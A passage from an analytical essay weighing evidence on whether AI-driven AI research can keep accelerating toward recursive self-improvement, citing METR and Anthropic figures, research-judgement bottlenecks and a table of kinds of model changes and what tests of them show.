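Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt that self-improvement can stay inside the laboratory. A program can be only so fast, and a score can't exceed 100%. Bot Mutiny's summary says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In Burtsev's model, progress similarly gets harder as a research approach nears exhaustion. In one setting, $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$, where capability $x$ runs from 0 to 1. If $\chi a$ stays at 4, gains grow until the approach is half exhausted and then fade. A major discovery, if someone makes one, could extend the range.

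Making such discoveries depends on research judgement, which may be highly sensitive to shift. Chen and colleagues split the choice of research direction into checking whether an idea works and deciding which ideas to check. Better tests help only with the first. If an AI system that chooses its own experiments wrongly dismisses an approach, it never runs the experiment that would reveal the mistake. A test on past research questions would not detect this problem, because other people chose the questions and ran the experiments.

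METR's findings give this side some support. Bot Mutiny reports that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, and that a shortage of electricity or capital could limit that growth.

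The opposite case starts from the fact that most AI research takes place on computers, where a laboratory can change its methods and measure the results without waiting for the public. Poor judgement about which idea to try matters less when experiments are cheap. The laboratory also doesn't need to wait if a new model's users are its own researchers. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the same finding but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

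AI research could also accelerate without AI that is good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could feed back into AI research and accelerate it even while systems remained unreliable at ordinary work. In that case, distribution shift would delay economic effects more than research progress. But a system's capabilities might be too narrow, making it very good at some kinds of optimisation but unable to find the other algorithmic improvements that its successors need.

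AI is also improving on loosely specified tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. These tasks are still very different from choosing a research programme, but the gain weakens the claim that AI is improving only on problems with one clear answer.

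The evidence so far favours the second view on one point. Progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, probably by a lot, despite the need to test changes in the outside world. The evidence doesn't settle how far this speed-up can go. Arguing for a slowdown requires evidence that research judgement is slow to test as well as sensitive, because a laboratory can discover many bad research choices within days by running the experiments. Arguing for continued acceleration requires evidence that gains on checkable work keep improving the research that produces the next gains. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish data that would help, including their spending on people, data, experiments and running models for research, and the share of technical advances that comes from AI.

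To measure sensitivity as well, a laboratory would have to record which of the five kinds each accepted change belongs to, its measured gain, and what happened to that gain in use. The public figures from METR and Anthropic don't divide progress in this way. The classification below is an inference from the earlier evidence on each kind of change, and its last column gives the little that is known about their shares:

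| Kind of change | What a passed test shows | What further evidence it needs | What is known of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper execution of the same behaviour | With a proof of sameness, equal quality on any mix of work | None about quality, but a separate test of any new use of the saved time | Companies report individual savings, but these don't add up to a share of progress |
| Gains on a fixed benchmark | A real gain on that benchmark, if the test guards against noise and reuse | Fresh tasks, and tasks from the new work if the goal is wider than the benchmark | METR's figure of about 1.9 measures progress on benchmarks, not which changes caused it |
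| New affordances | Performance on old tasks with the new tool available | A sandbox trial, then requests from people who know about the tool | Unknown, as the survey's categories mix new tools with other changes |
| Longer tasks | Performance up to the length tested | Full-length runs, including recovery from mistakes | Unknown, though reasoning models seem to have driven much of the measured acceleration |
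| Changes to the environment, the data or the test | Performance under the old conditions and the old standard | A test that the change can't alter, checks on rare cases, and a trial long enough for people to adapt | Unknown, though a quarter of the surveyed papers concern evaluators |
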